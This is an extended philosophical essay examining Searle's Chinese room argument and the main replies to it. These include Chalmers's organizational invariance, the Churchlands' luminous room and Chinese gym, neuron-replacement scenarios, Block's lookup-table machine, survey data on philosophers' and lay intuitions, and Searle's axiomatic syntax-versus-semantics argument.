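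In 1996, Chalmers proposed that a simulation of X is an X whenever being an X is an organizational invariant, which is a property that depends only on a system's functional organization, that is, on how its parts affect one another. To test whether a property is an organizational invariant, we imagine replacing the system's parts with others that interact in the same way. Being wet does not survive this change, because it depends on water, and neither does digesting pizza, because the new parts may have no effect on cheese. The ability to work out sums does survive.

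This test does not immediately settle whether a simulated brain would understand, but it shows why Searle's example of a simulated storm does not settle it either. Storms depend on the material they are made of, and the dispute is about whether minds do too.

According to Searle, people put minds in a different class from storms because they think that brains and computers both process information and storms don't. He replies that if "processing information" involves knowing what the information is about, as it does when a person reads a story, the computer doesn't do it. If it only means taking something in, changing it and putting something out, then stomachs, thermostats and hurricanes do it too, and the similarity between brains and computers is trivial.

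A functionalist can reject both options. A system might process information in a sense that requires much more than what a stomach does but doesn't presuppose understanding. Its states might vary reliably with things in the world, combine with one another and guide its actions, as on the causal theories of meaning. Boden made a related point in 1988 when she said that the information-bearing functions supported by the biochemistry matter psychologically, rather than the biochemistry itself.

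### Powers equal to the brain's

According to Searle's biological naturalism, processes among neurons cause conscious states, which are higher-level features of the brain. He says that intentionality is just as likely as lactation or photosynthesis to depend on the biochemistry that produces it. It follows that anything else with a mind must have causal powers at least equal to those of a brain.

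Searle explains the word "equal" with an example about cars. To drive a car as fast as a gasoline engine does, an electric engine must produce at least as much power. This requirement does not specify how the electric engine works, and Searle says his conclusion likewise does not specify the mechanism another thinking system would need. For all we know, he says, silicon chips or vacuum tubes might work.

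As far as we know, Searle says, specific neurons firing in specific arrangements cause every mental event, from thirst to thoughts about theorems. For example, a peptide called angiotensin II triggers particular firings in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, and those firings cause certain kinds of thirst. By contrast, he says, one could build a computer from old beer cans and wires and power it with windmills.

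The thirst example shows that a particular chemical helps cause thirst in us, but not whether the thirst depends on the chemical itself or on the job it does. If another substance set off the same firings, a person might feel just as thirsty. Searle doesn't say which features of the firings matter, and he gives no method for finding out whether a silicon chip has the necessary power. The engine comparison is misleading here because an engineer can measure horsepower. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the psychologist Howard Gardner concluded that whether AI can produce intentionality remains an open question until Searle gives a more precise account of it. Pinker thinks we already know roughly where the brain's powers lie, namely in patterns of connection that carry out the right information processing.

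Searle's vagueness makes his rejection of particular materials hard to assess. In 1980 he dismissed water pipes, wind, stones and toilet paper as "the wrong kind of stuff" for a mind. In 1990 he said only that a thinking system, "whether made of silicon, beer cans or whatever", would need the relevant powers. The later statement is more careful, but it gives him no reason to be certain that water pipes couldn't have those powers. He can still say that if pipes had a mind, they would not have it just because they ran a program.

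On Dennett's reading, Searle holds that if an object lacks the power to cause mental phenomena, you can't give it that power by reorganizing how its states lead to one another. Dennett disagrees, and thinks such reorganization is precisely what could give something a mind. But he also thinks it unlikely, as an empirical matter, that anything but an organic human brain could run the right sort of program. He and Searle could therefore both predict that beer cans will never think, Searle because running a program isn't enough and Dennett because the cans couldn't run the right one.

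Searle also accuses his opponents of dualism, the view that the mind is separate from the body. Supporters of strong AI say that the program is what matters and that any machine can run it. On that view, he says, the mind has no essential connection with the brain, and even an immaterial soul or a "Hegelian world spirit" could run the program. Some of his critics accept this. In 1984, David Cole and Robert Foelber described a mind that changes, neuron by neuron, from a material basis to an immaterial one. But the accusation is weaker than it sounds, because a role that many things can fill may still be filled only by physical things. Anything that holds a door open can be a doorstop, but doorstops are still physical. Similarly, a functionalist can say that every actual mind is physical and still deny that minds have to be made of neurons.

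Research on the brain could eventually favor one side. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites Anthony Hudetz's 2012 review of anesthesia research, which suggests that people lose consciousness when anesthetics disrupt connections and the flow of information in the cortex. Functionalists will have some support if consciousness turns out to depend on that fairly abstract level, and Searle will if it depends on processes inside the neuron. The anesthesia findings don't settle the question, because a drug that interrupts the flow of information also changes the chemistry of the cells that carry it.

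### The luminous room

In January 1990 *Scientific American* published Searle's article and a reply by Paul and Patricia Churchland, philosophers at San Diego who drew heavily on neuroscience. Searle had by then restated his case as an argument from three axioms: programs are formal, minds have meaningful contents, and syntax by itself is neither the same as semantics nor enough for it. In *Could a Machine Think*, Churchland and Churchland (1990) agree that the Chinese room does not understand Chinese. They object that Searle can't claim to know that the third axiom is true, and that it already contains most of the conclusion he wants to draw from it.

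They support this with a story about James Clerk Maxwell, who suggested in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves. An opponent might have argued as follows:

1. Electricity and magnetism are forces.
2. The essential property of light is luminance.
3. Forces by themselves are neither the same as luminance nor enough for it.
4. Therefore electricity and magnetism are not enough for light.

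To support the third step, the opponent describes a man in a dark room who moves a magnet up and down. According to Maxwell, this produces electromagnetic waves, so the room should be full of light. But the room is pitch-black, and it seems inconceivable that anyone could make light just by moving forces around.

We now know that the opponent is wrong. The man moves the magnet about 10¹⁵ times too slowly, and the waves he produces are too long and too weak for our eyes to detect. But if Maxwell had said this in 1864, people would have laughed. His best answer would have been that his opponent had assumed in the third step what was supposed to be proved, that the dark room was no evidence about the nature of light, and that scientists needed to find out whether electromagnetic waves behave as light does. The Churchlands recommend the same answer to supporters of classical AI. They also recall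 that Bishop Berkeley could not see how waves in the air could be sound, and that Blake and Goethe found it inconceivable that small particles could be light.

Searle replies that the two cases differ. Physicists explain light by describing what electromagnetic radiation causes. The symbols 0 and 1, considered simply as symbols, cause nothing except the next step of the program when the machine is running, so we don't have to wait for research into their hidden powers. If the Churchlands mean the machine's physical states instead, he accepts that there is an analogy. His computers give off heat and humming noises, and he sees no *logical* reason why they couldn't also give off consciousness, though he considers the idea scientifically out of the question. But that consciousness would come from the hardware, which strong AI treats as irrelevant.

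The luminous room is a good answer to anyone whose only argument is that the Chinese room obviously contains no understanding. Searle's reply relies instead on a claim about what programs are. He treats a program either as abstract symbols, which have no effects, or as a particular piece of hardware. Chalmers's functional organization is a third option, a pattern of real causes and effects that different materials can share. Searle would have to show that this organization also lacks the power to produce a mind, which does not follow from the fact that abstract symbols such as 0 have no effects.

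### Parallel networks and the Chinese gym

Although the Churchlands defended classical AI against Searle, they did not expect it to succeed. Researchers had found that programs for recognizing objects took far longer than the human visual system, even though signals travel about a million times faster in a computer than in a brain. Programs also needed huge stores of knowledge, and the larger the store, the longer it took to find the relevant part. The Churchlands concluded that these machines had the wrong architecture.

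Paul and Patricia Churchland pointed to several differences between a brain and an ordinary computer. The brain processes signals along millions of pathways at once. Each retina sends it almost a million separate signals simultaneously, while a desktop computer in 1990 handled 8, 16 or 32. A neuron is also a fairly simple unit, and it responds to its inputs by firing faster or slower instead of switching between two fixed states. Finally, groups of neurons often send fibers back to the groups that send fibers to them, which lets the brain adjust how it processes sensory input.

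Engineers had begun to build simple models with some of these features. In the small neural networks the Churchlands describe, a row of input units passes a pattern of activity to a middle row through connections of different strengths. Each middle unit adds up the signals that reach it, and the resulting pattern passes to a row of output units in the same way. The connection strengths determine which output each input produces. The network uses no rules about symbols, and the Churchlands hoped that machines built on this plan might think.

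Searle answered that his argument refutes this hope as well. He imagined a Chinese gym, a hall full of men who speak only English and do the work of the network's units and connections. With suitable adjustments, the men could produce correct answers to Chinese questions, but none of them would know any Chinese, and the system as a whole would have no way to learn what the words meant. The gym closely resembles Block's nation of telephone users, but on a smaller scale.

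The Churchlands suggested that a large enough gym might have mental features that none of its members have, just as a whole brain does: "No neuron in my brain understands English, although my whole brain does." Searle grants that this is possible but says that it has "nothing to do with computation". Having granted it, he can no longer use the gym as evidence that a network could not understand.

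Searle's case then depends on a second argument, that a serial machine can compute any function that a parallel machine can, one step at a time. In 1990, researchers usually ran their networks on serial computers anyway. The man in the original room is a serial machine. Searle says that if the man doesn't understand Chinese just by doing the computations, the network doesn't either.

Copeland considers both of these arguments fallacious. In 2002, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he wrote that the leap from part to whole is even more glaring in the gym than in the room. He also accused Searle of committing the simulation fallacy himself. Searle correctly points out that we can't reason in this way:

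- X simulates Y.
- Y has a certain property.
- Therefore X has it too.

A computer simulates a storm, and the storm is wet, but the computer stays dry. Copeland observes that the argument from equivalence has this form:

- X simulates Y.
- X lacks a certain property.
- Therefore Y lacks it too.

Here X is the man, Y is the network, and the property is understanding Chinese. The two patterns are logically equivalent, so if one is invalid, so is the other. The second would let someone argue that real storms leave everyone dry because simulated storms do.

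Searle can avoid this charge if we read him literally. He says that the network doesn't understand Chinese *solely by virtue of* its computations, which leaves open whether it understands Chinese for some other reason. On this reading, the man is a counterexample to the claim that the computation is always enough for understanding, and Searle needs nothing more against strong AI. But the network might still understand Chinese because of how its parts act on one another, and if so, Searle has given no argument against the Churchlands' machines. The counterexample also works only if nothing in the room understands Chinese, and so far Searle has shown only that the man doesn't.

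Copeland's doubt about whether a clerk could simulate every brain also applies to networks. Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag showed in 1994 that no Turing machine can simulate certain networks whose connection strengths are arbitrary real numbers, which can require infinitely many digits. Brains may also contain true randomness, whereas ordinary computers use numbers that only look random. These possibilities limit the argument from theoretical equivalence, but it still applies to any network that researchers have run on an ordinary computer, since a patient man could work through every step.

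Andy Clark took a position between Searle and the computationalists in his 1991 book *Microcognition*. He agreed that a computer running Schank's program knows nothing about restaurants, but thought Searle was wrong to extend this to networks. In Clark's view, brains matter because they have flexible substructures that rule-based programs lack. He defended "microfunctionalism", the view that a mind is made up of the causal roles of small units, like those in a network, rather than large units, like a restaurant script. This is still a form of functionalism, so Clark would have to say that a system of pipes with the right fine-grained organization has a mind.

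### Replacing neurons one at a time

In the water-pipe and gym examples, we judge a finished system that looks nothing like a brain. Zenon Pylyshyn, in a 1980 reply to Searle quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia, started with a normal brain instead. Suppose surgeons gradually replace your brain cells with integrated circuits, each programmed to give the same outputs as the original cell for the same inputs. Pylyshyn wrote that you would in all likelihood go on speaking exactly as you do now, "except that you would eventually stop meaning anything by it". He offered this as a consequence of Searle's position and expected readers to find it absurd.

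The encyclopedia connects the story with the Chinese room. A disease destroys a patient's neurons one by one. Surgeons install a tiny artificial neuron beside the first dead one, and Searle controls it by radio from his room. When neighboring neurons stimulate it, a light comes on in the room. Searle then follows his program and turns valves and switches, which makes the artificial neuron release neurotransmitter as the original would have. Neither Searle nor the patient knows about the other. As the disease progresses, Searle takes over more neurons. The patient's behavior never changes, because each replacement affects its neighbors as the original did.

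There are several things one could say about whether he still understands what he says.

| Verdict | After one neuron | After half of them | After all of them | What one must accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| His understanding never changes | Full | Full | Full | A system with no living neurons understands |
| It stops suddenly | Full | Full or none | None | One neuron can make the difference between full understanding and none |
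| It fades | Almost full | Partial | None | A man who half understands his own words speaks perfectly and notices nothing that he can report |
| Exact replacement is impossible | He may already behave differently | – | – | No device can match everything a neuron does to its neighbors |

A sudden stop is hard to believe, since there seems to be nothing special about the ten-billionth neuron. Fading is more plausible, and Searle can point out that understanding comes in degrees. We can't rule it out by arguing that no single replacement makes a difference. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something else, but if we keep going there is no heap. Fading would still be strange, because the patient would show no sign of it. People losing their grasp of a language hesitate, use the wrong words and complain. The patient would discuss the plot of a novel as well as ever,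 and if we asked whether he was following the conversation, he would say yes.

Chalmers argued in 1996 that if we can imagine turning one system into another, it is implausible that only the first has a basic mental property such as conscious experience. The change can be sudden. In one of his thought experiments, a switch transfers control back and forth between living brain tissue and a silicon copy. If only the tissue supported experience, each flick of the switch would start or stop the person's experience without interrupting the sentence they were speaking.

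This is an argument from implausibility, and Searle's supporters can accept the strange result. They can say that the patient's "yes" is no evidence that he understands, because the replacements would make him say it whether or not he did. That is correct, but Searle relied on the operator's report of understanding no Chinese. If a person's report about his own mind can be badly wrong, the operator's denial needs independent support too.

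If the last verdict is right, Searle does not have to choose. Perhaps a neuron affects its neighbors in so many chemical ways that only another neuron could replace it. This may well be true, but it is a claim about what engineers can build. It would make minds hard to copy without showing that a perfect copy of the brain's organization would lack a mind. Searle was willing to suppose that a computer could simulate the brain in complete detail.

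Searle can also accept that the patient would go on understanding if the silicon circuits had the brain's causal powers, which he has never ruled out. But he must deny that giving the right output for each input is enough for the circuits to have those powers. He therefore needs to name some further property of neurons that affects whether the patient understands but has no effect on anything the patient does or says. He doesn't identify one in his account of causal powers.

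Once Searle controls every artificial neuron, no living neurons are left, and everything the patient says depends on a man in a distant room who turns valves according to a program. This is the system of water pipes with the patient's body and radio links added. If functionalists say that the patient has understood his own words throughout, and that only the organization of his brain mattered, they must also accept the strange conclusion that the man's valves and switches are now part of what understands those words.

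## How far behaviour and intuition can be trusted

The patient whose neurons Searle takes over by radio keeps talking exactly as before. To conclude that he no longer understands, we would have to disregard everything he says and does, which is the kind of evidence we normally use to decide whether someone understands.

### The other minds reply

Supporters of the other minds reply say we know that other people understand Chinese, or anything else, only from their behaviour. A computer could in principle pass the same tests, so anyone who attributes understanding to other people on this basis must also attribute it to the computer. The roboticist Hans Moravec defends a version of this reply. Long before, Descartes held that speech is enough to show that something has a mind. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, Turing in effect agreed with him about intelligence but replaced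 speech with typing.

Searle replies briefly that the problem is what he attributes to other people when he says they have cognitive states, not how he knows that they have them. He argues that it can't be just computational processes and their output, because these can exist without the cognitive state. He adds that it is no answer "to feign anesthesia", since cognitive science presupposes that minds are real and knowable, just as physics presupposes this of physical objects.

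Searle is right that behaviour can be evidence for understanding without being what understanding consists in. A doctor may diagnose measles from a rash without thinking that measles *is* a rash, and a child with red paint on his face does not have measles. But Searle also says that the computational processes and their output can exist without understanding, and he bases this on the Chinese room. People who doubt that the room lacks understanding will not accept this claim.

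Critics imagine visitors from another planet who learn Chinese, bargain over prices and make jokes that people laugh at. We would surely say they understood Chinese, and we could not defend this by pointing to a shared biology. The Stanford Encyclopedia remarks that reserving judgment until after a brain scan or a post-mortem might risk offending them. If their behaviour is enough evidence of understanding, the same behaviour in a robot would seem to be enough too. Searle's remark about what cognitive science presupposes does not answer this, because presuppositions can be false, and Turing designed his test partly to stop prejudices about unfamiliar bodies from affecting our judgment.

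Searle can agree about the visitors, since he allowed that Martians might have minds. As with the convincing robot, he treats behaviour as evidence but thinks other information can outweigh it, particularly the knowledge that something is only running a program.

This position is consistent but has an awkward consequence. Suppose we examined the visitors and found an organ that stores symbols and transforms them by fixed rules. If nothing else explained their conversation, Searle would have to say they had never understood any of it, while his critics would say we had discovered *how* they understand. More conversation would not settle the dispute, since both sides already agree about what the visitors say.

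### Whether understanding could have evolved

If Searle is right, two speakers could behave identically even though only one understands. The Stanford Encyclopedia argues that this makes it hard to explain how understanding evolved. Its argument uses philosophical zombies, which look and behave like normal humans but have no conscious experience. Since Searle ties understanding to consciousness, zombies would not understand anything on his view.

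If some of our ancestors had been zombies, who behaved just like the others but understood nothing, both kinds would have run when someone shouted that there was a leopard in the tree. Leopards would have caught them equally often, and potential mates could not have told them apart. Natural selection favours a trait only if it affects survival or reproduction, so it could not have favoured understanding over its absence.

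Searle could answer that traits also spread as by-products. Blood is red because of the haemoglobin that carries oxygen, and our ancestors could inherit the colour even if it was not useful. Similarly, if the brain processes that let them talk sensibly also produced understanding, selection for sensible talk would have brought understanding with it, and they may never have had any zombies to compete with.

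This explains how we could have come to understand things, but it implies that understanding has no effect on behaviour. We normally think that people run from the leopard *because* they understand the warning. Searle's better answer is that understanding does affect our behaviour, even if a machine could produce the same behaviour without it. Similarly, birds need wings to fly even though helicopters can fly with rotors instead. Selection could have favoured understanding because it was how brains produced useful behaviour.

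I think this defeats the simple form of the evolutionary objection. But the objection is still a problem in the case of the patient, where Searle needs neurons to have a property that matters to understanding but not to behaviour. Selection could not have favoured such a property for its own sake, so he would have to treat it as a by-product after all.

### A machine that looks up its replies

In 1981 Block described a machine that would pass a behavioural test without doing anything we would call thinking. This "Blockhead" is a giant lookup table that stores a correct response for every possible conversation of limited length (Choi, 2026, *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*).

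Suppose someone types, "Did you enjoy your hamburger?" The machine finds the entry that matches this opening and prints the reply stored next to it, "No, it was burned." The person then types, "So why did you leave a tip?" The machine finds the entry that matches all three lines so far and prints, "I felt sorry for the waiter." Because it always looks up the whole conversation, its replies fit what it has already said. The people who filled in the table made all the decisions about what it would make sense to say.

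Within its limit, Blockhead could converse as well as a person, but hardly anyone would say that it understood hamburgers. This is a strong objection to the view that the right answers guarantee understanding, and it counts against Kurzweil's version of the systems reply. Some defenders of AI accept the point. In a 2002 paper that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, Herbert Simon and Stuart Eisenstadt agreed that Searle had refuted "logical strong AI", the thesis that a program that passes the Turing test *necessarily* understands. They defended only the empirical thesis that a computer can be programmed to satisfy our ordinary criteria of understanding.

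Functionalists can accept the point too, because they care about what happens between the question and the answer. If you believe that your hamburger was burned, the belief affects whether you complain, what you tell your friends and whether you go back to the restaurant. If the cook convinces you that the black was only sauce, all of these may change together. Blockhead has no state that works like this. If we change one of its entries about the hamburger, every other entry stays the same. So although it gives the same answers as someone who believes the hamburger was burned, nothing in it has the causal role of that belief.

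Rey complained in 2002 that Searle gives functionalism the "blackbox" character of behaviourism, as if functionalists were interested only in inputs and outputs. Functionalists also care about the processing in between, so they can hold that people understand and that Blockhead, which looks up its replies in a table, does not. However, Searle directs his argument at every program, not only those like Blockhead.

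### Arithmetic in the room

Searle says little about what is in the man's rulebook, but Choi argues that it can't be a very thick phrasebook that works like Blockhead. People outside the room can ask in Chinese for the sum of any two numbers. There are infinitely many such questions, so a finite rulebook can't list all the answers. It must contain a method for working them out.

One of Choi's examples is 7,823 + 4,567. The man could solve it with a table of the 100 sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying:

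1. In the last column, 3 and 7 give 10, so he writes 0 and carries 1.
2. In the next column, 2 and 6 give 8, and the carried 1 makes 9.
3. Then 8 and 5 give 13, and he has nothing to carry, so he writes 3 and carries 1.
4. Finally, 7 and 4 give 11, and the carried 1 makes 12.

The answer is 12,390. With the same rules he could add two twenty-digit numbers that nobody had added before. A table covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 9,999 would need 100 million entries, and one covering every pair of numbers with up to twenty digits would need 10⁴⁰.

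Choi applies the same reasoning to geography, history and the other subjects of open-ended conversation, and uses it to define *knowing*. A system knows a subject if its description stays the same length while the number of independent correct answers it can give grows without limit. By this definition, a system that adds by carrying knows addition, while one that looks up sums in a table has only memorized them.

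But the room does not have to add arbitrary numbers to pass the Turing test. A native speaker would refuse to add two numbers of a million digits each, and the respondent in Turing's own example gets a five-digit sum wrong. A finite table could include refusals for all questions that are too long. Choi concedes that Block's challenge "appears to survive" for conversations of limited length, and argues instead from the size of the table. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words there are 10⁴⁰⁰ possible strings of 100 words, while the observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms.

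This is a good reason to think we will never encounter Blockhead. If a real machine can answer a wide range of new questions, it must be doing something more efficient than looking up whole conversations. Behaviour is therefore better evidence about what happens inside a machine than Block's example might suggest. But Block needed only the possibility of such a machine to show that passing the test is not the same as understanding.

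The argument gives less support to the claim that there is understanding in the room. Suppose the man does the sum above in Chinese numerals by following rules about their shapes. He writes the right answer without knowing that the marks are numbers or that he is adding them. Choi attributes the knowledge to the rulebook, rather than to the man or the whole room, and treats consciousness as a separate question. But Searle already accepted that a program could answer as well as a native speaker, and a method that gives new answers is still a program.

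Choi's definition differs from the ordinary idea of knowing in other ways. By this definition, a circuit that adds any two numbers up to a fixed length does not know addition, because longer numbers would require a larger circuit, but a short page of instructions for carrying does know it. The distinction between a general method and a device of limited size is useful, but whether the room understands Chinese is a different question. A functionalist might say that using a general method is part of understanding. If so, the arithmetic argument removes one reason for dismissing the room, that it might be no better than a phrasebook.

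### Whether the argument relies on intuition

Block wrote in his 1980 commentary that the force of Searle's argument depends on "intuitions that certain entities do not think". He argued against deferring to these intuitions because we sometimes have good grounds for overruling an intuition, and because we may need to revise our concept of understanding if certain robots turn out to belong to the same natural kind as we do. A natural kind is a group whose members share some important underlying nature. Many people once found it obvious that whales were fish, and they changed their minds because of what zoologists discovered, not because their intuitions changed first.

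Dennett called the Chinese room an "intuition pump", a term he coined while discussing it with Hofstadter. His complaint is that the story makes its conclusion feel obvious without giving a good argument for it. Small details can produce this feeling. When Dennett said that he understands English and his brain doesn't, Searle replied that this was like saying that he digests pizza and his stomach doesn't. In a letter to The New York Review of Books, Dennett pointed out how much the comparison changes if we replace "digest" with "eat" or "enjoy", since it sounds sensible to deny that a stomach enjoys pizza but silly to deny that it digests it.

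Dennett and Searle disagree about intuitions in general. In reply to Searle's 1995 review in The New York Review of Books, Dennett wrote that consciousness would remain a mystery until we found some "dead obvious intuition" and showed it was false. He may be right, but we would still have to work out which intuition to give up. Paul Thagard proposed in 2013 that every thought experiment in philosophy has an equal and opposite one. Cole's conscious neurons, which can't believe that together they understand English, are a good candidate for the opposite of Searle's operator.

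Searle has two intuitions about the room that should also be judged separately. One is that the man does not understand Chinese, and the other is that nothing else in the room does. Larry Hauser questioned even the first in 2002. Searle says "it seems to me quite obvious that I understand nothing", and infers that he understands nothing. Hauser compares this inference to that of Descartes, who could clearly imagine existing without his body and wrongly inferred that he could exist without it. People who understand a language normally know that they do, but perhaps the man understands Chinese unconsciously.

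I don't find this very plausible. Hauser is right that seeming not to understand is different from not understanding, but Searle does not need to rely on how things seem to the man in this case. Suppose someone passes the man a note in Chinese that says the building is on fire and he should leave by the back door. He looks up the symbols, hands out a polite reply and stays in his chair. He also can't translate the note or point to the word for "door". His behaviour outside the program is what we would expect from someone who knows no Chinese.

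If the man in the room receives a warning in Chinese about a fire and doesn't leave, he hasn't understood it. The program could still have produced a second mind that understands Chinese, since that mind would have no control over the man's legs. Our only reason to deny that such a mind exists seems to be the feeling that a man with a rulebook couldn't produce one, and this is the intuition that Block and Dennett distrust most.

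### Whether the room is too slow

If a reply took a billion steps and the man in the room completed one every second without sleeping, he would need almost 32 years to produce it. In his 1987 essay "Fast Thinking", Dennett argued that speed is "of the essence" for intelligence. An animal that takes a week to work out that a leopard is approaching is not intelligent in any practical sense, however complicated its reasoning. On this view, a fast computer could be intelligent even though a man running the same program by hand would not be.

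Maudlin replied in 1989 that extreme slowness violates no necessary condition on thinking or consciousness. The Stanford Encyclopedia adds that meeting aliens who processed information a thousand times faster than we do would not show that we don't understand our own languages. It also notes that Searle's claim is about understanding, not quick thinking. Dennett himself measures speed against how fast an animal's surroundings change, so a very slow thinker could still be intelligent in a world that changes very slowly.

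Pinker, by contrast, thinks speed affects our *judgment* about the room. In the Churchlands' luminous room, the man waves his magnet too slowly for us to see any light, and Pinker says that Searle has similarly slowed down the mind's computations until we no longer think of them as understanding. This is compatible with Maudlin's reply, because a slow mind could be real but hard for us to recognize.

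We can test Pinker's suggestion by speeding the man up. If he could follow a billion rules a second, he could hold a normal conversation with the people outside, but he still wouldn't know what it was about. So slowness does not explain our judgment about the man. It may well affect our judgment about the system, since a room that replied to jokes at once would be much harder to think of as a man with some paper.

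Pinker also claims that Searle is only exploring facts about the English word "understand". People are reluctant to use the word outside typical cases, he says, but nothing scientific depends on it. He cites a science fiction story in which aliens refuse to believe that humans can think, because our heads are full of meat. The story is a good warning against trusting our intuitions about whether unfamiliar materials can think, but it doesn't show that the dispute is only about a word. Supporters of strong AI claim that a computer understands in the same sense as a person, so they too think the question has a right answer.

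### What people judge about the room

An argument that relied on an intuition would be weaker if people did not share that intuition. For *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), Bourget and Chalmers surveyed professional philosophers in the autumn of 2020. They invited 7,685, mostly in English-speaking countries, and 1,785 (23 percent) completed the survey. They assigned each of 60 additional questions, including one on the Chinese room, to a random sixth of the participants, though others could choose to answer it. PhilPapers' *Survey questions* gives the wording as "Chinese room: doesn't understand or understands?"

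| Answer | Number | Percent |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or lean toward "doesn't understand" | 692 | 67.1 |
| Accept or lean toward "understands" | 184 | 17.8 |
| Other | 154 | 14.9 |

These percentages leave out people who skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it. Bourget and Chalmers warn that the philosophers who chose to take part, or to answer extra questions, may not be typical.

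Searle's verdict on the room is clearly the majority view, but it is unclear whether the survey question is about the man, the system or a virtual mind. A supporter of the robot reply could answer "doesn't understand" because the room has no camera, and still expect a robot to understand. Other results from the survey suggest that many philosophers do not rule out machine minds in general. Asked which groups have some conscious members, 39.2 percent included future AI systems and 26.8 percent rejected them. Searle also allowed that people might build a conscious machine, so these figures are not evidence against his view either. No survey question covered whether a program could be enough by itself.

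Experiments on people without philosophical training give less clear results. Buckwalter and Stich (2014), in *Gender and Philosophical Intuition*, recruited Americans through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's website for small paid tasks, and analysed the answers of those who had taken no philosophy courses. Participants read about Jenny, who speaks only English and answers Chinese notes with the help of a manual. They then rated their agreement that "the computational system consisting of Jenny and her instruction manual" understands the Chinese, from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). Men agreed more than women did.

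Other researchers did not find this difference. Seyedsayamdost (2013), in *On Gender and Philosophical Intuition*, repeated the experiment with 103 people on Mechanical Turk, and men and women both averaged 3.31. In a sample of 80 people from SurveyMonkey, men averaged 3.66 and women 3.82. Adleberg, Thompson and Nahmias (2014), in *Do men and women have different philosophical intuitions?*, gave the story to 158 students at Georgia State University and found no significant difference between men and women.

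Seyedsayamdost's averages are all a little below 4, the middle of the scale, so people leaned only slightly towards Searle's side. Their answers also varied widely, with standard deviations from 2.02 to 2.59. The largest possible value on this scale is about 3, when half the people choose 1 and the other half choose 7. Evidently, not everyone found it obvious that the system understands nothing.

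A more serious limitation of these experiments is that Jenny's manual is Block's lookup table, not a program like Schank's. She finds the string of symbols that matches the one on the note and copies the reply listed for it. A functionalist could completely disagree that Jenny's system understands Chinese and still think that a better program would. People might have judged the system differently if the manual had contained rules for working out the replies.

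### Searle's appeal to logic

Searle presents his conclusion as a matter of logic. He argues that programs are defined purely by their form and minds have mental contents, so "it follows immediately that the program by itself cannot constitute the mind". If that is right, the story only illustrates the conclusion, and it doesn't matter how the room strikes us, how fast the man works or how many philosophers agree.

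But in addition to these two premises, the conclusion requires Searle's third axiom, that syntax is not enough for semantics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he supports this axiom with the Chinese room itself. If so, his appeal to logic still depends on the intuition that nothing in the room understands. To do without that intuition, he would have to show from the nature of programs that they can't produce meaning.

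## Whether programs are only syntax

Searle tried to show this in his 1984 book *Minds, Brains and Science*, and again in 1990, by arguing from general premises about programs and minds. If the argument works, its conclusion doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions about the man in the room.

### The argument from premises

In the 1990 version, Searle calls his premises axioms:

1. Programs are formal, or syntactic.
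2. Human minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself is neither constitutive of semantics nor sufficient for it.
4. Therefore programs are neither constitutive of minds nor sufficient for them.

A is sufficient for B if A guarantees B, and constitutive of B if B consists in A. For example, being an unmarried man is constitutive of being a bachelor.

To check whether the conclusion follows, suppose that some program is sufficient for a mind. Anything that runs it then has a mind and so, by the second premise, has thoughts with content. By the first premise, the program is only syntax. Syntax would then be sufficient for semantics, which contradicts the third premise. The argument is valid if its terms keep the same meaning throughout, but "program" can mean either a set of instructions or the process of running them, and the third premise has a weak and a strong reading.

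Searle needs the strong reading, on which no syntax is sufficient for meaning, and Shaffer disputes that claim. Some very complicated syntax might guarantee meaning even though merely having some syntax does not. Similarly, having straight sides is not sufficient for being a square, but having four equal straight sides that meet at right angles is.

### Whether the room proves the third premise

Searle says that the room "demonstrated" the third premise, but also that the premise is at one level true by definition and that he takes it as a logical truth.

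If the Chinese room is meant to prove the premise that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics, the premise is no more secure than the inference that the whole system doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. Searle could instead treat the premise as true by definition, with the room only illustrating it. But the concepts of syntax and semantics can differ even if some syntax guarantees semantics. We define "lightning" and "electrical discharge" differently, yet lightning is an electrical discharge.

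When the Churchlands accused him of begging the question, Searle answered that imagining the third premise to be false leads to inconsistencies. Suppose shuffling the symbols does produce thoughts in Chinese. The operator gets bored and interprets the symbols as chess moves. Someone looking through the window finds she can interpret them as stock market predictions. Searle asks whether the system now has a Chinese semantics, a chess semantics or both. Since there is no limit to the possible interpretations, he concludes that the symbols have no meaning of their own.

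This is a good argument about marks on paper, which mean whatever their users agree on. But a neuroscientist could also read the firings in a Chinese speaker's brain as chess moves, and this wouldn't change what the speaker was thinking about. Searle would say that her brain has causal powers that give her thoughts a definite content. If so, whether a process has definite content depends on whether it has those powers, however many ways observers can interpret it.

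### Recipes and crumbly cakes

A program on a disk in a drawer doesn't answer questions. Strong AI is a claim about running programs, and a running program is a physical process in which one state of a machine causes the next. Chalmers used this point in 1996 to parody Searle's argument:

1. Recipes are syntactic.
2. Syntax is not sufficient for crumbliness.
3. Cakes are crumbly.
4. Therefore following a recipe is not sufficient for making a cake.

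The conclusion is false, since people make cakes by following recipes every day. The argument mistakenly applies what is true of the recipe's text to the process of following it. That process can produce a crumbly cake even though the printed recipe isn't crumbly. As Murphy (2019) explains, Chalmers calls the recipe a "syntactic object" and wants to relate the abstract domain to the concrete one.

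Searle can give a good reply. A cake recipe specifies flour, butter and a hot oven, and these make the cake crumbly. A program does not specify what the machine should be made of. A recipe formal in this sense would read something like "mix three measures of X with one of Y, add Z, and wait". A baker who followed it might get a cake, but a builder who used sand, cement and water could get concrete. So following a purely formal recipe is not enough to make a cake, and Searle can say that minds are like cakes in this respect.

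The parody therefore shows that Searle's argument needs another premise, but not that his conclusion is false. He has to add that whatever a running program has beyond its syntax depends on the particular machine. That raises the question of whether minds depend on the brain's materials or on its organization, which his argument was supposed to make it unnecessary to answer.

Chalmers accepts much of the first premise. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he says that we specify computations syntactically, and that a definition of running a program should not mention meaning. Some Turing machines, such as those with randomly chosen rules, have no interesting interpretation, yet a computer can run them. But he thinks running some programs may result in meaning.

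Chess shows how this could happen. Its rules specify how each piece moves but include nothing about forks, in which one piece attacks two others at once. Forks are still common in play, whether the pieces are wood or ivory. A set of formal rules can therefore have consequences that aren't stated in the rules and don't depend on the material. This doesn't show that meaning is such a consequence, but it does show that the formality of programs isn't enough to rule it out.

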